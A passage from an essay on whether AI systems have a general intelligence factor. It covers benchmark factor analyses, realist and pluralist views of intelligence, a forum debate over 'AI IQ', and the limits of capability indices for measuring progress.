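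Release date matters here, as it did in Krakauer's data, and accounted for about half of the variance in the leading factor. Removing the date trend lowered that factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the estimate is so imprecise that the true drop could be zero. The trend reflects real improvement in later models, but it is little help to someone comparing two models released in the same month.

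Both tests also use only leaderboard scores. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three remained among the predictors, and nobody checked the predictions against real jobs. The 79.4% therefore shows that one number summarizes these scores well, but not that it will predict success on work that no benchmark covers.

### Realists and pluralists

The dispute is also about what intelligence is. According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realists hold that one computational process underlies intelligence in every system, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists hold that there are many such processes, that we can understand each only in the setting where it developed, and that ranking different kinds of system is impossible or meaningless.

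Desert ants illustrate the disagreement. An ant finds its way home across bare ground by tracking how far and in which directions it has walked. In a forest, it would do better to use landmarks. A pluralist concludes that no method of navigation is best everywhere. A realist replies that both methods approximately solve the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty. The pluralist answers that only human observers see one problem, because an ant and a person have different bodies, goals and surroundings.

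In a passage quoted in The New Atlantis, Kevin Kelly argues that if intelligence had a single dimension, we should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. This is a good challenge to anyone who claims to have such a ranking. But it doesn't refute realism, because something could be real even if researchers had no way to measure it.

Pluralism shares a difficulty with Sternberg's proposal to judge animals by how well they solve their own problems. Under either, every surviving species would count as intelligent, so the word would no longer distinguish anything. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that pluralists could instead compare how dangerous, efficient or innovative particular systems are.

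Neither realism nor pluralism settles whether to use a single number. Even if there were one universal process, the best version of it might depend on the time, memory and energy available, so realists needn't expect a single ranking. Pluralists can accept an index for a limited purpose. For example, we can measure how often an ant and a robot get home across the same stretch of desert without deciding whether they are solving the same problem. Oldenburg and colleagues also describe a middle position, which is to believe in a universal process but test each ability separately because no universal measure is feasible yet.

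### The argument over an IQ for AI

*There is no IQ for AI*, a forum post written when GPT-4 was new, argues that AI has no equivalent of IQ or g. People couldn't agree whether AI systems then were at the level of a dog or a junior programmer, and no test could settle the question. Abilities had also arrived in an unexpected order. Programs mastered chess long before they could hold a conversation, and models that wrote rhyming poems couldn't count the letters in a word. The post concludes that we can't rely on a rising AI IQ to warn us before systems become dangerous.

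Several readers objected that positive correlations are to be expected, because larger models trained on more data get better at most things. Some pointed to studies that had already found a general factor, although others suspected that including many adjusted copies of the same models had inflated it. One reader proposed a modest meaning for "AI IQ", that success at one task partly predicts success at many others.

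The larger studies since then support this modest meaning. The post was wrong to deny that AI skills correlate, but its point about the order in which abilities appear still holds. A general factor compares models on existing tests. It doesn't predict which new ability will appear next, or whether a model that passes a law exam can count letters.

A strong general factor might not give much warning of dangerous skills either. One reader pointed out that if these skills are closely correlated, they may all arrive at about the same time, leaving less chance of seeing a relatively harmless one first.

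### What the number is for

A number can be useful for one purpose and misleading for another. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* describes using the index to follow the progress of leading models and make rough forecasts. These uses need only a population of similar systems and benchmarks that many of them share. But even within one population, it takes more to support a claim about how fast systems are improving than a claim about whether they are improving.

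Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best score accelerated by 90% in April 2024. Lewis suggests that the benchmarks may explain part of this. Many new tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning appeared around then, just as developers began to build models good at reasoning. The newer tests also separated models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones, so steady improvement could look like acceleration. Lewis admits that this evidence is far from conclusive. The models improved in either case, but the size of the change is uncertain.

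In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka (2026) similarly warns against reading much into the slope of a line whose units have no natural meaning. Lizka recommends tracking important milestones directly and comparing samples of different models' work side by side. These are harder to plot than an index, but they let a reader see what has changed.

It is much harder to rank a crow, a child and a language model with a single number. Lewis thinks a common axis works fairly well among people because their brains are similar, and among language models for the same reason, but that the two axes correlate poorly with each other. A crow has a third kind of mind, and there is no reason to expect its strengths to line up with either axis. There is also no obvious group to standardize the scores against, and the ranking changes with the task. The crow can find food in a wood, the child can learn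 a playground game by joining in, and the model can translate a contract.

There is also no single outcome that the number should predict for the crow, the child and the model. School grades can help check a child's score but not a crow's. Fourati, who proposed the coherence measure for AI systems, accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence even in those systems. One number could still rank the crow, the child and a robot controlled by the model on how well they find hidden food in an unfamiliar wood, but it would measure only that ability.
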